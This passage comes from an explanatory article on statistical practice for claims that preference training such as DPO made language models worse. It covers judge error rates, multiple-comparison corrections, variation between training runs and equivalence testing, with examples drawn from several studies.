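The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so the test now needs about 3,400 independent prompts instead of 1,220. With five pairs of answers per prompt, it would need about 970 prompts and 4,900 verdicts if the judge's mistakes are independent, and more if the judge tends to repeat a mistake on the same prompt.

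Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If the judge recognizes the old model's wins at a rate $q_1$ and the new model's at a rate $q_0$, a true preference $\pi$ appears as

$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\pi$ corrects the estimate from 52.4% to 54%. But it also divides the standard error by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.6, so it doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. The rates $q_1$ and $q_0$ have to come from comparisons that people have also judged, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to include their uncertainty in the final interval.

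Unequal error rates are more dangerous than equal ones because they can make readers appear to prefer one model when they don't. Suppose readers prefer each model half the time, but the judge recognizes 80% of the old model's wins and only 70% of the new one's. The old model then gets 55% of the verdicts. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this bias, and it makes the researcher more confident in a false result.

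Fiedler found that a judge can be much better at grading one model's answers than another's. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, where 0 is no better than guessing. In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could confidently favor the less accurate model. Researchers therefore need separate human labels for the old and new models' answers, especially if training changed the style.

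### Testing many qualities

A study might test whether training changed qualities such as clarity, tone, length and accuracy. If it tests eight independent qualities at the 5% level and training changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With eight tests, this raises the number of prompts needed from 1,220 to about 2,000. Holm's correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Another option is to name one main measure in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

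*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) used both Holm's correction and clustering to test whether models answer in the right language. On law exams in Bangla, three base models answered mostly in English 44% to 53% of the time. After fine-tuning, all three did so less than 1% of the time. The test grouped translations and repeated answers to the same underlying question into one cluster, which left 200 clusters. All three improvements were still significant after the correction.

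Smaller differences are often no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared standard DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics, training each five times. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher, with a p-value of 0.013. That would be significant for a single comparison, but correcting for 19 lowers the threshold to 0.0026. The variant may still be better, but five runs of each didn't provide enough evidence to show it.

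### One run or one method?

All the sample sizes so far concern one old model and one new one. Blaming a training method is a claim about what usually happens when developers use it, and each run gives a somewhat different model. If $r$ is the number of runs and $n$ the number of prompts, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}},$$

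where the two $\sigma$ terms measure how much the effect varies from run to run and from prompt to prompt. Adding prompts does nothing to the first term.

Suppose retraining the new model typically changes the old model's share of votes by 3 points. A 54% preference for the old model from one run would then be 1.3 standard deviations from an even split, even with a million prompts. Showing that the training method caused the preference would take about seven runs.

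In the Greek reasoning study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error from a test of 1,000 questions. They calculated that detecting their largest accuracy effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Both were more than they could run.

Large changes take far fewer runs to establish. *QLPO* (2026) tested a method for shortening answers with three runs each of the new method and the standard one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 69.0% and 68.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Average length fell from 9,256 tokens to 6,753, well beyond that variation. Changes in length may therefore need fewer runs than changes in accuracy.

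Repeated runs are useful only if they differ. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a software bug that made supposedly separate runs identical, so the results seemed to have no variation. A claim about a method should also specify the model, because in the same paper SimPO, a variant of DPO, did worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 7 billion.

### A writing score that fell by 0.9

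In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six alignment methods, mainly to study what changed inside the models. They also had GPT-5.4-mini score the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test with eight categories, including writing. SmolLM3-3B's writing score was 3.80 before this training, 2.90 after DPO, and 4.55 after KTO, a method that learns from single answers labeled good or bad. Taken alone, these scores suggest that DPO damages writing and KTO improves it.

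The paper reports 80 turns per model, or ten per category. Scores ending in 0.05 can't be averages of ten whole-number ratings, so each score may come from 20 ratings, probably two for each of ten prompts. Either way, each score is based on very few ratings, and the paper gives no error bars.

Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten prompts, the 95% interval for the change after DPO would run from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.5. Detecting a real drop of 0.9 points with 80% power would take about 40 prompts. Of SmolLM's seven versions, DPO had the lowest writing score and KTO the highest, a gap of 1.65 points. If all seven wrote equally well, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points.

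The same table has 144 changes from a starting score (six methods, eight categories and three models), so about seven would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The other models don't show a consistent pattern either. After DPO, the writing score fell from 6.70 to 6.30 for Llama and rose from 7.35 to 7.50 for Qwen. After KTO, Llama's rose slightly and Qwen's fell.

This DPO-trained SmolLM may write worse than its starting model, but the scores don't establish that, let alone that DPO harms writing in general. Sinha and colleagues don't claim that DPO generally does, and they describe SmolLM's results as comparatively flat. All three starting models had already been instruction-trained, so the comparison shows the effect of adding more preference training, not of alignment as a whole.

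One result in the table is much harder to attribute to chance. After training with a method called ORPO, Llama's average fell from 6.33 to 2.12, with large drops in all eight categories. This is convincing evidence that this particular model got worse, but not that ORPO was the cause, because the researchers report only one such model and trained it at ten times the learning rate they used for DPO.

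### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Small samples can also make a real loss look like no loss. If the old model wins 54 of 100 comparisons, the result isn't significant, but the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 44% to 64%, so readers might slightly prefer the new model or strongly prefer the old one. A developer who wanted to report no loss could run a test too small to detect one.

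A non-inferiority test prevents this by assuming the loss is unacceptable until the data rule that out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest loss that would matter. If the margin is a 54% preference for the old model, the new model passes only if the whole 95% interval for that preference is below 54%. If readers have no preference, the new model needs about 1,220 independent prompts for an 80% chance of passing, the same number needed to detect a 54% preference. If readers prefer the old model 51% of the time, it needs about 2,170, because the true value is closer to the margin.

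Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used a two-sided version, an equivalence test, to check whether DPO changed a small model's accuracy on tasks about financial filings by less than 5 points in either direction. Each task had 160 questions. Yuan trained the model eight times and required two 90% intervals to fit inside the 5-point margin, one for variation between runs and one for variation between questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to fall within the margin individually.

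| Task | Accuracy before and after | Change across runs | Change across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting filing details | 97.5% → 97.0% | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% → 95.2% | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Equivalence not shown |
| Choosing a category | 93.8% → 63.6% | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Not equivalent |

The loss on tool calls was probably real, because both intervals exclude zero. It averaged less than 5 points, but five questions accounted for 28 of the model's 45 new mistakes. A different set of questions could easily have produced a larger loss, so Yuan couldn't rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

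On the category task, a single run could have shown a loss anywhere from 17 to 45 points, so the runs had to be repeated.

Yuan also found that the scoring rule could create a false loss. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% under strict matching. Accepting harmless differences in format, such as "1" for "Item 1", raised it to 99%.

Yuan fixed the margin before seeing six of the eight runs, though the public record has no independent timestamp to confirm this. The timing matters because a wide enough margin makes almost any result "equivalent". In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, all five intervals fitted inside a 7-point margin. A reviewer suggested that margin after the results were in, so *PRISM* labels the finding exploratory.

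The margin should depend on what readers would lose. Yuan acknowledges that the 5-point margin was a judgment call, and for comprehension scores it could be far too wide. In Google's study of simplified texts, simplification raised readers' scores by 3.9 points, so a model could lose that whole benefit and stay within the margin.

An unreliable judge makes a test for no loss easier to pass, because its errors shrink the measured difference between models. If readers prefer the old model's answers 56% of the time, a judge that is right 80% of the time will pick them only 53.6% of the time, which is below a 54% margin. A claim of no loss therefore needs evidence that the measure can detect a loss, such as results on answers that researchers have deliberately made harder to follow.

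### The minimum report

Tu and colleagues propose that studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) should, at minimum, give each model the same number of attempts, use at least three random seeds and report error bars, and check how much scores change when the judge gets different instructions. Sampling new answers from a finished model with different seeds can't replace new training runs. A claim about communication also needs evidence from readers.

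| Premise | To claim a loss, report | To claim no loss, also report |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs changed | Model versions, settings, system prompts, how the prompts were chosen, and the answers themselves | Whether the measure detects answers made worse on purpose |
| The named training step caused it | The matched models, what differed in their training, and the result of every run | An interval across runs that stays within the margin |
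| The change is worse for the intended readers | Who the readers were, what they needed, the main measure chosen in advance, and results before and after any adjustment for length | The largest acceptable loss, the reason for choosing it, and proof that the choice came before the results |
| Chance and errors of judgment don't explain it | Numbers of prompts, votes and ties, an interval clustered by prompt, every quality tested and the correction used, and the judge's error rates for each model | An interval across prompts that stays within the margin after allowing for the judge's errors |

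Retraining is usually the expensive part. A team that can afford only one run can still show that a particular model became harder to understand, which is what its users need to know. But the team can't conclude from that run that the training method would have the same effect on another model.
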